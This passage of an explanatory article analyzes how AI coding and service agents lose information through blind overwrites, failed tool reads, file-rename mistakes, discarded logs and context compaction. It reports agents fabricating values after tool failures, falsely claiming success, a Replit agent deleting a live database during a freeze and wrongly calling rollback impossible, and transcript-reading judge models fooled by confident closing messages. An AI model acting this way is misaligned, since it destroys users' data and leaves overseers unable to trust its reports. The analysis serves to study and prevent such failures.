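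The size of the improvement is uncertain. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the module for 25 games, the model chose safely in only 84% of them. In a larger task, the agent had to break into a simulated network with 64 possible hidden states, and the average scores were too close to rank the three setups. No action in the simulated network changed the hidden state, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent notices that an action is about to destroy information.

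### Mistaking what an action did

An agent that reads a value before overwriting it can still lose the value if the read fails and the agent doesn't notice. Suppose the service returns the status "ok" and the text "[REDACTED]" in place of the number. An agent that counts this as a successful read will overwrite the number with 45, believing it has a copy of the old value.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested how Gemini 2.5 Flash handles replies like this. The researchers wrote 1,024 requests for exact values from fictional internal systems, such as an account balance or a stock level. The model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable. An answer counted as dishonest if the model gave a value that the tool's reply didn't support or declined for an invented reason. The main results cover the 688 requests for information that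 the tool was meant to provide.

With a typical instruction to base answers on the tool's output, 14.1% of the answers were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error or a timeout, reported as such | 0.0% |
| "ok", with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| "ok", with the value corrupted | 23.3% |
| "ok", with outdated information | 18.6% |
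| "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The model acknowledged failures that the tool reported but was much less reliable when it had to detect them itself. It did worst when something other than a value appeared where the value should have been. Adding one sentence that required the model to state whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering cut the overall rate to 0.87%.

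That remedy would help an agent whose read has failed, but not one that has made a blind write, because the write succeeded. The service's "ok" is true, and an accurate status flag would also be "OK".

An agent can also believe that a change happened when it did not. Google's Gemini CLI reportedly made this mistake in July 2025, when it tried to move files into a folder it had failed to create.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

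A language model learns to continue text, much of it written by people who knew what they were doing. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains how training on such text can lead a model to draw false conclusions from its own actions, an error the paper calls self-delusion.

In one example, there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model is trained on records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box, so in these records a choice of box 1 is perfect evidence that the prize is in box 1. The model then has to choose without being given the prize's location. It picks a box at random, and if it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it infers with certainty that the prize is in the box it picked.

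The same could happen with the service. Imagine a model trained on the records of careful administrators, who always wrote back the original value. Let θ be the original value, a the command "write 30", and o the reply. If the model treats its own command as evidence, its belief becomes

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor is the chance that an administrator would write 30 if the original value was θ. It is 1 for 30 and 0 for 60, so the model becomes certain that the original was 30. The correct formula leaves that factor out:

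P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

Here do(a) means the agent itself chose the command, without knowing θ, so the choice carries no information about θ. The reply is "ok" for both values of θ, so the belief stays at ½.

In the box game, the delusion lasts only until the model opens its box, since half the time it will find a frog. In the service example, a wrong guess gets the same reply as a right one, so nothing the model observes will contradict its belief that it restored the original value.

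Reading the setting before the overwrite also prevents this error. Ortega and colleagues show that the two formulas agree once the agent has observed θ, because its action then provides no further information about θ.

The argument applies to statements as well as commands. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, and each time it accepts the correction and then goes back to cheeseburgers. A guess that an agent has recorded as fact in its working text can mislead it in the same way.

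It is unclear how much this affects current agents. The argument applies to models that learn only by imitation, and Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train a model to treat its own actions correctly. Developers now train agents extensively on the consequences of their own actions, which may have a similar effect.

### When nothing observable reveals the loss

So far, the agent has at least known that the service had an earlier value. Suppose now that the setting may have been empty. The agent writes 45, gets "ok", and reads back 45. It would observe the same thing whether it had overwritten a carefully chosen value or filled in an empty setting.

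Whether an agent can discover a loss is a question about its history. Let a run ρ be everything that happened, including what the agent couldn't see. Let h(ρ) be the part the agent knows, namely its actions and the replies, and let ℓ(ρ) be 1 if the run overwrote a value and 0 if it didn't. The agent can *diagnose* the loss from its history if every run that fits the history gives the same answer:

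h(ρ′) = h(ρ) implies ℓ(ρ′) = ℓ(ρ).

If that isn't yet true, the loss is still diagnosable when some plan is sure to make it true. Engineers similarly ask whether the sensor readings after a machine fault will eventually differ from those of every fault-free run.

Knowing that a value is gone is different from knowing what it was, and a slightly more informative reply can provide one without the other:

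| Reply to "write 45" | Does the agent know whether it overwrote a value? | Does it know which value? |
|---|---|---|
| "ok" | No | No |
| "ok, replaced a value" | Yes | No |
| "ok, replaced 30" | Yes | Yes |

The middle reply needs only one extra bit to distinguish it from "ok, was empty". That bit doesn't make repair possible, but with it the agent can raise the alarm while an administrator may still remember the number or a log may still hold it. Without it, the first sign of trouble may be a nightly job that fails because of the new setting. The loss can then be diagnosed only the next morning, when other evidence may have disappeared.

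### Knowing that one doesn't know

If an agent's model includes the original value, its belief after the blind write is split evenly between (30, 45) and (60, 45), which accurately reflects its uncertainty. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that when no observation can tell two possibilities apart, a correct belief update never makes an agent favor one more than it did at the start. However often this agent reads the setting, it won't become more confident that the original value was 30.

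An agent that models only a setting's current value would believe it was fully informed after overwriting it. It would see no difference between restoring the original value and changing the setting to any other number.

This mistake is hard for the agent to discover because its predictions are all correct. It expects a read to return 45, and it does. Learning systems usually improve a model by looking for prediction errors, and this model never makes any. After the write, both agents would score perfectly on a test of how well they predict the service's replies, so a test that distinguishes them would need to include questions about the past.

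An agent can't easily solve this problem by searching for what its model leaves out. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) studies a decision maker who is unaware of some available actions and can discover them only by exploring. In one example, if j actions remain undiscovered, the chance that t attempts find none of them is j/(j + t). If the decision maker knows that at most ten remain, it can be fairly confident after 190 failed attempts that none do, since the chance of missing all ten would be 10/200, or 5%. Without a known limit, it can't draw that conclusion, because for any number of attempts, some larger j would make the failure unsurprising.

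Even an agent that knows it is ignorant may not know when to give up. Chattopadhayay and Halder ran their tiger game with part of the belief module switched off, so that observations no longer changed the probabilities. The model's prompt gave the same even odds on every turn, and in 23 of 25 games it kept listening until time ran out. After a blind write, a working belief module would also give the model the same prompt every turn, because no read can change the odds.

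An agent could decide when to stop looking by comparing H, its present uncertainty about the old value, with L, the residual uncertainty. While L is smaller than H, looking further can help. After the blind write without a log, L equals H, so the agent should stop looking and either guess or ask. An agent can't compute L exactly for most real systems, but before each new read it can ask itself whether any possible reply would change what it does next.

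### False reports of success

When a repair fails, the user usually learns of it from the agent's final message, if at all. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a report as unfaithful if it claims that the agent completed the task as required but the record of the run doesn't support that conclusion. Both conditions are yes-or-no judgments.

If the agent guesses 30 and reports that it has restored the original setting, the report is unfaithful by this definition even if the guess was right, because nothing in the record supports the claim. A test that only compares the final setting with the correct one would count a right guess as an honest success. If half of such guesses are right, the test would miss half of the unsupported reports.

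*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used tests of the latter type, so its figures exclude any lucky guesses. It covers 9,876 recorded runs in which agents from eight model families handled simulated customer-service requests. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 36% of these failures, the agent claimed in its last message that it had done what the customer asked. In 44%, the agent said that it hadn't or transferred the customer, and the rest were unclear. The share of false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. It tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

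False claims made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the state of the phone independently. Advani cautions that telephone support is a single domain and may differ from the others in other ways. If the customer's check does explain the drop, a similar check would help less with a restored setting, because a user who checks the service will find a 30, just as the agent reported.

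In a second set of tests, older models worked with simulated apps for email, payments and music, and recorded at the end whether they had succeeded. They recorded success in 76% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. That figure excludes agent designs that always recorded success. Many of the false successes came from agents that read a lot of data, changed nothing, and declared the task complete. Most of these errors are therefore failures to act, and they provide little evidence about how often agents hide or overlook damage.

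A common safeguard is to have a second model read the transcript, but this worked poorly in the customer-service runs. Advani asked five models to distinguish false successes from real ones, and measured how often each judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because the judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. When each method flagged a tenth of all runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%, though half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

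If an agent overwrites a setting without reading it and later "restores" it to 30, a judge who has only the transcript can't tell whether 30 was the old value, because the transcript contains no more information about that value than the agent had. But the judge can check that the agent never read the setting before changing it, which is enough to show that its claim to have restored the setting is unsupported.

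### Recognizing that a task is blocked

Agents do better when a failure is visible, at least if nobody presses them for an answer. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a necessary tool had visibly failed, such as when an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. Human annotators checked 3,600 of the models' resulting replies to the user.

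Under ordinary instructions, 22.8% claimed a success the model had no evidence for. The first three models tested, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, made almost no such claims when the user's request was neutral or merely urgent. When the user insisted on a choice between fixed answers, the rate was 85%. Each type of request came with different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference suggests that the models could usually recognize a blocked task, and that some kinds of request led them to answer as if it weren't blocked.

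When every reply had to include the status, the evidence for it, the limitation, and the next action, false claims of success fell to 0.8%, and the share of useful replies rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. In the service example, an agent using this format would have nothing to list as evidence for its claim that the original value was 30.

Sethi and colleagues also found that agents were honest about visible failures. The blind write produces no visible failure, since the command succeeds, the test runs, and the service accepts the final value. An agent would have to notice on its own that it is missing information, and neither experiment tested for this.

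### Calling a repair impossible when it isn't

An agent can also make the opposite error and give up on something it could still repair. Zhu and colleagues used only blocked tasks, so their results don't show whether the four-part format would make agents too quick to report failure. Sethi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, when given no special instruction about tool output, declined for an invented reason in about 1.7% of its answers. For instance, it sometimes denied having an ability that its tool plainly offered.

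In the best-known case, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the application's live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. It then told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved version, was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

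The deletion was therefore reversible all along through the rollback. Lemkin's account doesn't establish why the agent said it was irreversible. The agent may have lacked a correct description of its platform, or it may have produced a plausible explanation without checking. In either case, its claim was based on an incomplete list of the available actions.

Proving that a repair is impossible takes more evidence than proving that it is possible, because the agent has to rule out every plan, including those that use tools it has never heard of, rather than find one that works. An agent can therefore rarely support the claim "this cannot be restored", but it can usually say "I know of no way to restore this" and list the methods it has tried.

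The stronger statement can also do damage. A user who believes it may rebuild the database from scratch, cancel the old storage, or let the saved versions expire, and any of these could destroy the last copy. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false report that recovery was impossible, he could have made it impossible by taking one of these steps.

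## Overwritten and deleted files

An agent can destroy a file's contents, or keep the contents but lose track of which file they belonged to. Both are easy to do because the same command may move, rename or replace a file, depending on what is already at the destination. If an agent moves many files to the same name, each one can overwrite the one before it, leaving only the contents of the last.

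### A folder that may never have existed

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, on a Windows computer. According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*, Gupta's post about what happened later disappeared, but a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage quotes parts of it. With WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), which summarizes the post, these quotations give the following sequence:

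1. Gupta asked Gemini to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".
2. Gemini found that it couldn't rename the folder it was in, and tried another approach.
3. It ran `mkdir` to create the new folder in the parent folder, next to the old one.
4. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk stands for every file, and the two dots stand for the parent folder.
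5. It found the subfolders still in place, because `move *` moves only files, and tried to move them separately.
6. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked Gemini to undo the changes. Gemini couldn't find the files either and declared them lost.

In Gupta's analysis, step 3 failed and Gemini didn't notice. If the folder had existed, step 4 would have put each file inside it with its name unchanged. Because there was no folder, Windows renamed each file in turn to "anuraag_xyz project", overwriting the previous one, until only the last file remained.

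On this account, Gemini falsely believed that the folder existed. The first rename lost only the file's original name. The merging began with the second rename, because the result no longer depended on what the first file had contained. Gemini tried to undo the move by reversing the action it believed it had taken, so it searched for the files in a folder that didn't exist.

Gemini could have caught the failure while every file was still in place by checking the exit status of `mkdir`, which is zero only if the command succeeded, or by listing the parent folder. The check has to confirm that the new item is a folder, because after the first rename an item called "anuraag_xyz project" would exist and a test for the name alone would pass. Ending the destination with a backslash also helps, because Windows then accepts only a folder. When a commenter in the Hacker News discussion tried this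 with a missing folder, Windows returned an error that it couldn't find the path and moved nothing.

Gemini told Gupta that its security settings prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If so, it had sent the files somewhere it couldn't check. An agent in that position should copy the files first, and delete the originals only after someone confirms that the copies arrived.

A similar false belief does no damage if no later action depends on it. In *Antigravity bug*, a user of another Google coding tool reports that the tool said it had finished its edits and the tests passed, but six rounds of checks on the disk found none of the claimed changes. The old files were still there because the tool hadn't deleted or replaced anything on the assumption that its edits existed.

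### What the commands could have done

Gupta's explanation may be wrong. Gupta admitted to knowing almost nothing about how Windows commands work and to writing the analysis with AI help. Readers on Hacker News disagreed about what `move *` does when the destination is missing. One wrote that it stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another wrote that it creates the folder and that this was easy to verify.

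The manuals are inconclusive. Microsoft doesn't describe the repeated renaming in its documentation for `move`, but notes that the command asks before overwriting a file unless it runs in a batch script. An O'Reilly reference for Windows XP mentions a prompt to confirm "creation of a directory", which suggests that at least some versions could create one.

The answer also depends on which program interprets the command. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes the session record as a PowerShell conversation, and PowerShell has its own version of `move`. According to Microsoft's *Move-Item*, when this version moves several files to a missing folder, the first file takes the folder's name and the command then reports an error because a file of that name already exists. But Gemini CLI's documentation from that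 month, *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, states that the agent's commands went to cmd.exe, the older Windows interpreter. Gupta may therefore have started Gemini from PowerShell without PowerShell handling the move.

Each possibility should have left different traces:

| What `move *` did | What should remain | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gave every file the same name | One file with the folder's name | A commenter found no such file in the session's output |
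| Refused to move several files | All the files, where they were | The project folder had lost its files |
| Created the folder | All the files, in the new folder | Gupta couldn't find the folder |
| Renamed the first file, then stopped | One renamed file and the rest untouched | The project folder had lost its files |

None of these fits everything people reported. Gupta also reports that the renamed file ended up in the original folder, although the two dots in the command refer to the parent folder. The safest conclusion is that Gemini continued without confirming where the files were. Checking both folders after step 4 would have shown which of the four cases had occurred.

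The dispute also matters for whether anything was irreversible. Gemini told Gupta that it had sent the files to "an unknown location" and also that the failure was irreversible, but the first statement doesn't support the second. If `move` did create a folder somewhere, the files were intact, and a search of the whole disk might have found them. Gemini's confession was a guess about what had happened, as was the Replit agent's claim days earlier that a rollback was impossible.

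According to *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, Gemini CLI has since switched to PowerShell for Windows commands, so the same command may now have a different effect. An agent that learned what `move` does from old examples can't be sure whether it will merge the same files on the current computer.

### How 883 images became one

The second case has a clearer mechanism. A user asked the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to rename hundreds of photographs on a Mac, changing the first part of each name and keeping the number at the end. According to the user's report, *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, about 883 images became a single file of roughly 50 kilobytes. About 250 other files in the folder, which the user had asked the agent to leave alone, were unharmed.

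The agent had written a loop that extracted part of each old name and built a new name from it. The loop read the extracted part from BASH_REMATCH, a variable that the bash shell fills in when a name matches a pattern. But the Mac was running a different shell, zsh, which left the variable empty. Every new name was therefore the same, and each `mv` (the Unix command for moving and renaming files) overwrote the previous image.

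In mathematical terms, a rename is a function from old names to new ones. Let F be the set of files, g(f) the name that file f receives, and g(F) the set of different names that result. If no new name belongs to a file that already exists, the number of files lost is

|F| − |g(F)|.

The intended function was one-to-one, since 0001 and 0002 would have kept their different numbers. It would have given the 883 files 883 different names and lost none. The actual function was constant, so it gave every file the same name and 882 files were lost.

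`mv` has a safeguard against this, but the loop bypassed it. When given several files at once, `mv` fails if the destination isn't a folder, as a test in the Hacker News discussion shows. The loop called `mv` separately for each image, so each command looked like an ordinary rename, and the problem was visible only in the full list of commands.

Several checks would have revealed the mistake, some of them much earlier than others:

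| Check | What it would have shown | Images already lost |
|---|---|---|
| Print the planned commands without running them | The same new name on every line | 0 |
| Count the different new names | 1 instead of 883 | 0 |
| Look at the first renamed image | Nothing where the number should be | 0 |
| Count the images after the second rename | 882 instead of 883 | 1 |
| Count the images at the end | 1 instead of 883 | 882 |

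The third check is probably the easiest for an agent that has already started. After one rename, the agent still knows which image it renamed and can restore the old name. The merging hasn't begun, so a trial on a single file is harmless and exposes the fault. An agent that waits to count at the end learns only how much it has lost.

Renaming a batch of files can destroy some of them even when every new name is unique. Suppose an agent has photographs 1, 2 and 3 and wants to raise each number by one. If it starts with photograph 1, renaming it to 2 destroys the original photograph 2. The next command renames that file to 3, destroying the original photograph 3, and the last renames it to 4. Only photograph 1 survives, under the name 4. Starting from the highest number avoids the problem. More generally, the agent has to check each new name against the files that exist at the time of that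 rename, as well as against the other new names.

The Linux version of `mv` has an option, `--no-clobber`, that stops it from replacing an existing file. With it, the Cursor agent's loop would have renamed the first image and left the other 882 unchanged. If the images were numbered without gaps, the agent could have worked out the first image's old name, because it would be the only one missing.

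### What survives on the disk

An overwritten file may still exist in part. A folder on a typical Unix file system is a list of names, each pointing to a record of which disk blocks hold the file's contents. Renaming a file on the same disk changes the list but doesn't move the contents. Giving the second image the first image's name made that name point to the second image's record. The first image then had no name, and the system marked its blocks as free without necessarily erasing them.

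For this reason, a Cursor employee who replied to the 883-file report suggested recovery software, which searches free blocks for old contents, and called the odds "medium". Recovery is less likely if a program has written new contents over the old ones in the same blocks. It is also less likely on many solid-state drives, because the operating system tells the drive which blocks are free and the drive may then clear them.

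In the terms used earlier, the residual uncertainty can stay low for a while after an overwrite, because someone could still read the old blocks. It rises when the system reuses them. A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a lost file occupied k blocks, and new data fill a fraction q of the free space at random. The chance that every block of the lost file survives is about

(1 − q)ᵏ.

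A deleted 50-kilobyte image takes up 13 blocks of 4 kilobytes each. If new data fill 1% of the free space at random, the image has an 88% chance of surviving intact. If they fill 10%, the chance drops to 25%. A one-gigabyte video, with about 250,000 blocks, would almost certainly be damaged in either case. Real systems don't choose blocks at random, so neighboring files tend to survive or disappear together, but larger files are still more likely to be damaged.

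New data can overwrite lost files even when it is unrelated to them. Downloading recovery software to the same disk can overwrite the images it was meant to find, and so can saving the recovered images there. An agent that keeps working on the problem also writes logs and temporary files, which can do the same damage. Each of these writes succeeds and leaves every visible file unchanged, so the agent gets no warning that it is destroying evidence.

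In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user reports that Antigravity, Google's coding agent, wiped an entire C: drive. Afterward, the agent gave some sensible advice. It warned that the user could overwrite the disk space that had held the files, recommended running recovery software from an external USB drive, and suggested using another device to look for copies in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. But it also assured the user that the files were still magnetically present on the disk. It could know this only if the drive was magnetic and nothing had yet reused the space.

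Copies elsewhere are usually a better place to start than free blocks, since a person can look for many of them without writing to the damaged disk:

| Where to look | What may be there | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A synchronization service with version history | Earlier versions, with their names | The end of the retention period, often 30 days |
| A snapshot (a saved state of the whole disk) | The folder as it was at one moment | The system's own cleanup when space runs low |
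| The camera, phone or memory card | The original photographs | New photographs, or someone clearing the card |
| Free blocks on the disk | Contents, often without names | New data, or the drive's own clearing |

Synchronization helps only if the service keeps old versions, since a plain mirror copies the deletion or overwrite. Old versions also expire, so residual uncertainty can rise while the agent does nothing. An agent that spends a month trying to reconstruct deleted photographs could miss the chance to download them.

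The Cursor user found no local snapshots and no way to recover the photographs through Time Machine, Apple's backup system. But the camera might still have had them, so they weren't necessarily gone.

### When the contents survive without their names

Suppose recovery software found all 883 photographs. The user's problem still wouldn't be over, because such software often recognizes an image by its format and can't tell what it was called. The old names recorded which bag each photograph belonged to and its place in the sequence. Without them, and with no other clue, the photographs could have been in any of 883! orders. Identifying the right one takes

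log₂(883!) ≈ 7,400 bits,

which is less than a kilobyte. The images themselves came to tens of megabytes if the survivor's size was typical. So the information about their order was tiny by comparison, but having every photograph wouldn't supply it. The camera may have stored a time inside each image, in which case sorting by time might restore the order. If the bag numbers appeared only in the names, someone would have to recognize the bags.

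The same thing can happen with settings. Suppose an agent is about to change fifty services, each of which is equally likely to use 30 or 60. It saves every old value first, but in files numbered 1 to 50 in an order that nobody recorded. After the change, it opens the files and finds thirty values of 30 and twenty of 60. It has lost none of the values, yet it doesn't know which service should get which. Fifty bits were needed to specify the settings at the start. Knowing only that twenty of them were 60 leaves

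log₂(50! / (20! × 30!)) ≈ 45 bits

still missing. If every file had said 30, the missing names wouldn't have mattered, since all fifty services would need the same repair.

Old file contents can survive on a disk without showing how recent they are. If an agent overwrites a service's setting in a text file, a search of the disk's free blocks might find one fragment that reads "limit = 30" and another that reads "limit = 60". One could be the value the agent overwrote and the other a value from last year. The agent can't tell which is which unless a date or some other record connects a fragment to the version it overwrote.

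Version-control systems handle this better because they identify contents independently of the names people use. In the Hacker News discussion, a programmer describes telling a coding agent to fix a commit that included unrelated files. The agent ran `git reset --hard HEAD~1`, which moves the current branch back by one commit and discards uncommitted changes to the files Git tracks. Git still stored the commit removed from the branch, and the programmer found it by searching for commits that no name pointed to. Git would have had no copy of edits that nobody had staged or committed.

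Losing a file's contents is worse when the user needs those exact contents. Another programmer in the same discussion watched Claude, Anthropic's model, start on a task that the to-do list already marked as done. It deleted the existing database code and began writing new code. If the goal was a working program, a replacement could have been good enough, since many different files can do the same job. But a new file can't replace a photograph of a particular bag, or a setting that someone chose for reasons they never wrote down.

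An agent may also delete a file because it expects to recreate it from a copy in its working text. One user of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, reports that it damaged a file while editing, announced that it would delete the file and recreate it from memory, and then no longer had enough of the original in its working text to do so. Copilot offered an undo for the latest step of file changes. Without that, deleting the damaged file would have removed any intact lines, which the agent needed to fill the gaps in its memory.

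## Dropped logs and discarded context

A lost log is harder to notice than a lost photograph, and people may not miss it until they need to find out why something failed.

### Routine maintenance that erases the cause of a fault

A log is a record of events that a program writes as it runs. The simplest way to lose one is to truncate it, or cut the file to zero length. Agents and administrators do this to free disk space, and the service keeps writing new entries.

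Log rotation deletes old entries automatically. When a log file reaches a set size, the system renames it, starts a new file, and deletes the oldest one if there are too many. Suppose a service keeps five files of 10 megabytes each and normally writes 1 megabyte an hour, so its logs go back about two days. Then a fault makes it write a thousand 200-byte error lines a second. In a little over four minutes, these errors replace everything logged before the fault, including any entry that would have explained it, and the logs contain only symptoms.

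Restarting a process discards its memory, including its lists of unfinished requests and open connections. On Unix systems, a restart can also destroy the contents of a log that an agent has already deleted. Those contents stay on the disk while the service keeps the file open, and an administrator can still copy them through the running process. The restart closes the file and frees its blocks.

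Rebuilding a container can erase even more. A container is an isolated copy of a program, with its own files, created from a fixed template called an image. Restarting a container normally keeps the files it has written, but replacing it discards any that aren't stored outside it. The new container starts in the same state regardless of what went wrong in the old one.

*Returning to Development States* (2026) includes a test in which agents had to repair a service. The researchers designed the task so that success depended on a database outside the code repository. Agents that started again from nothing succeeded in 0 of 5 runs, as did agents that got back only their saved code changes. Agents that got back a snapshot of the whole machine succeeded in 4 of 5. In the more ordinary tasks the researchers tried, the repository already held most of the useful progress.

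### Two faults with the same symptom

Suppose the service's setting limits how many requests it handles at once, and the limit is 45. One night, during a burst of traffic, the service stops answering. There are two possible causes, and they need opposite repairs:

| | Limit too high | Limit too low |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 45 requests at once used up the memory | Waiting requests filled the queue |
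| Last log entry | "out of memory" | "queue full" |
| Right repair | Lower the limit to 30 | Raise the limit to 60 |
| After a rebuild | Running, limit 45, empty log | Running, limit 45, empty log |

An agent that reads the log first knows which repair to make. If the log is inside the container and the agent rebuilds the container before reading it, the log is lost. The agent then has to guess which repair to make, and a wrong guess makes the fault worse.

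Losing the log is less final than overwriting a setting, because the cause of the outage is still there. The next burst of traffic will stop the service again, and the agent can then read the new log. It could also send test traffic to a copy of the service. The residual uncertainty about the cause is therefore zero, but the agent now needs another outage or an experiment to find it.

Other entries in the log may be gone for good. Suppose the log also listed the requests in progress when the service stopped, and some of the customers who made them had paid but not received their orders. A later outage will show which fault the service has, but it won't identify those customers because it will involve different ones.

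### Collecting evidence before restoring service

Computer-security investigators have a standard rule for this situation. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, also known as RFC 3227, advise administrators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. They give this example of an "order of volatility" for a typical system:

1. The processor's registers and cache
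2. Memory, the list of running processes, and network tables
3. Temporary file systems
4. The disk
5. Relevant logs on other machines
6. The physical configuration and network layout
7. Archival media

Copying a large disk can take hours, and the contents of memory will change while it runs. If the administrator copies memory first, the disk's contents will probably still be there afterward. For the same reason, Brezinski and Killalea advise against shutting a machine down before collection is complete, and recommend collecting everything before analyzing any of it.

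Collecting evidence can also destroy it. Some common copying programs change the recorded access time of every file they copy. An administrator who keeps an automatic transcript of the investigation should save it on a different disk from the one being investigated, because writing to that disk can overwrite deleted data that is still recoverable.

The order describes how long evidence tends to last if nobody interferes, but an agent also has to consider its own next action. A log on disk normally outlasts the contents of memory, but rebuilding the container destroys both. Before a rebuild, the agent should copy everything inside the container that it might need, starting with whatever is changing fastest.

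Preserving evidence can conflict with getting the service running again. Brezinski and Killalea noted in 2002 that reinstalling a system had become much faster, which made this "easy option" more attractive, while archiving evidence had become little easier. Containers have since cut many reinstallations to seconds.

A rough calculation can show how long a delay is worthwhile. Suppose an agent that restarts without evidence picks the wrong repair half the time, and a wrong repair leads to another outage with probability r, lasting D minutes. Saving the evidence first prevents, on average,

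rD / 2

minutes of later downtime. If r is 0.8 and D is 60, this comes to 24 minutes. Copying the log takes seconds and saving the process's memory perhaps a few minutes, so both are worth doing. The answer changes if the fault is unlikely to return, or if a minute of downtime now does much more harm than a minute later. An agent with a spare machine can often avoid the choice by starting a replacement there and leaving the failed service as it is.

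### How text leaves an agent's context

A language-model agent's working text is among the information most at risk of being lost, because the surrounding program may remove it at almost any moment. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that runs on some long tasks average several hundred thousand tokens each, more than many models can hold. The surrounding program therefore has to shorten the text, usually in one of three ways.

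Truncation drops the oldest turns, so if the agent read the setting early on, both the read and its reply disappear.

Clearing tool results removes old replies but keeps a record of the commands. In the version Salle and colleagues tested, the program keeps the last turn and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output, and replaces each older result with a short notice that it was cleared. The agent can still see that it read the setting, but not that the answer was 30.

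Compaction usually takes four steps, which *Slipstream* (2026) describes:

1. The text reaches a threshold, and the program pauses the agent.
2. A model, often the same one, receives the text and writes a summary.
3. The program puts the summary in place of the original text.
4. The agent continues from the summary.

Many programs compact the context when it fills 90–95% of the window, according to Salle and colleagues, but *Slipstream* cites advice from Anthropic to compact some kinds of work at only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. The summary is typically 90–99% shorter than the text it replaces, and *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that it is not guaranteed to keep the same details from one run to the next. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that compacting at regular intervals often interrupts an unfinished subtask.

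In the service example, the riskiest time is between the write and the repair. Suppose a user asks the agent to test the service with a limit of 45, then restore the old limit, and not to restart the service while customers are connected. The agent reads 30, writes 45, and runs the test, whose long output triggers compaction. The summary reads: "Testing the service with a limit of 45. The limit is set and the test has run. Next, report the results."

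Everything in this summary is true, but it leaves out the original value, the agent's own change to the limit, and the user's restriction. If only the value were missing, the agent would know it had something to restore and could ask for help. Without a record of the change, it has no reason to restore anything. It might also restart the service while customers are connected, because it no longer knows about the restriction.

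Even a detailed summarizer prompt may not preserve the old value of a setting that the agent has changed. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces a prompt with separate headings for decisions, constraints, unanswered requests and exact identifiers. The last heading is for items the model must copy exactly, such as file paths, port numbers, hashes and dates. The old value of a setting doesn't clearly belong there. The prompt also asks the model to remove "stale duplicate detail" when it updates an earlier summary. If the agent has changed a limit from 30 to 45, "the limit is 30" looks stale, but the agent needs that number to restore the setting.

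### What the agent can fetch again

Discarding text does little harm if the agent can get it back by repeating the command that produced it. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a compaction method that relies on the agent being able to do this. The method shortens each tool call to a brief signature, keeps tool results of up to 500 characters, drops longer ones, and writes no summary.

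An agent can recover discarded text by repeating the call that produced it only if the call would still return the same reply. If the agent first took action a in state s and the state is now s′, this requires λ(s′, a) = λ(s, a), where λ(s, a) is the reply to action a in state s. After "write 45", a second read returns 45, even if the first read returned a different value.

| Text that has left the context | What the agent gets if it tries to fetch it again |
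|---|---|
| A file that nobody has changed | The same text |
| The output of a test | Similar output, if the conditions are the same |
| A setting the agent has since overwritten | The new value |
| A list of the agent's own changes | Nothing, unless the changed systems keep a history |
| A restriction from the user | The restriction, if the agent thinks to ask |

With this method, the first compaction keeps the reply "30" because it is short. But each compaction discards what the previous one kept, so the second removes the number unless the agent has mentioned it again since the first. If the agent had read the setting as part of a long configuration file, the reply would have exceeded 500 characters and the first compaction would have discarded it.

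The assumption holds up well on ordinary programming tasks. In a set of command-line tasks, the model Kimi K2.6 succeeded 61.4% of the time when the program compacted its text at 16,000 tokens, and 59.2% of the time with the full text. In separate coding tests, Nguyen and colleagues counted how often agents reopened files. Agents with the full text did so about 10.9 times per task. CliffCompaction, which leaves visible gaps, added about 5.0 re-reads, while ordinary summaries added 2.4. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a plausible summary discourages an agent from checking the source.

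Re-reading a file helps if the file hasn't changed, but it can make matters worse if the agent has overwritten a setting. An agent that has lost track of its own change may read the new value, 45, and save it as the original. At the end of the task it will "restore" 45, and if it checks the setting against its note, the two will match and the error will go unnoticed.

### Imperfect recall

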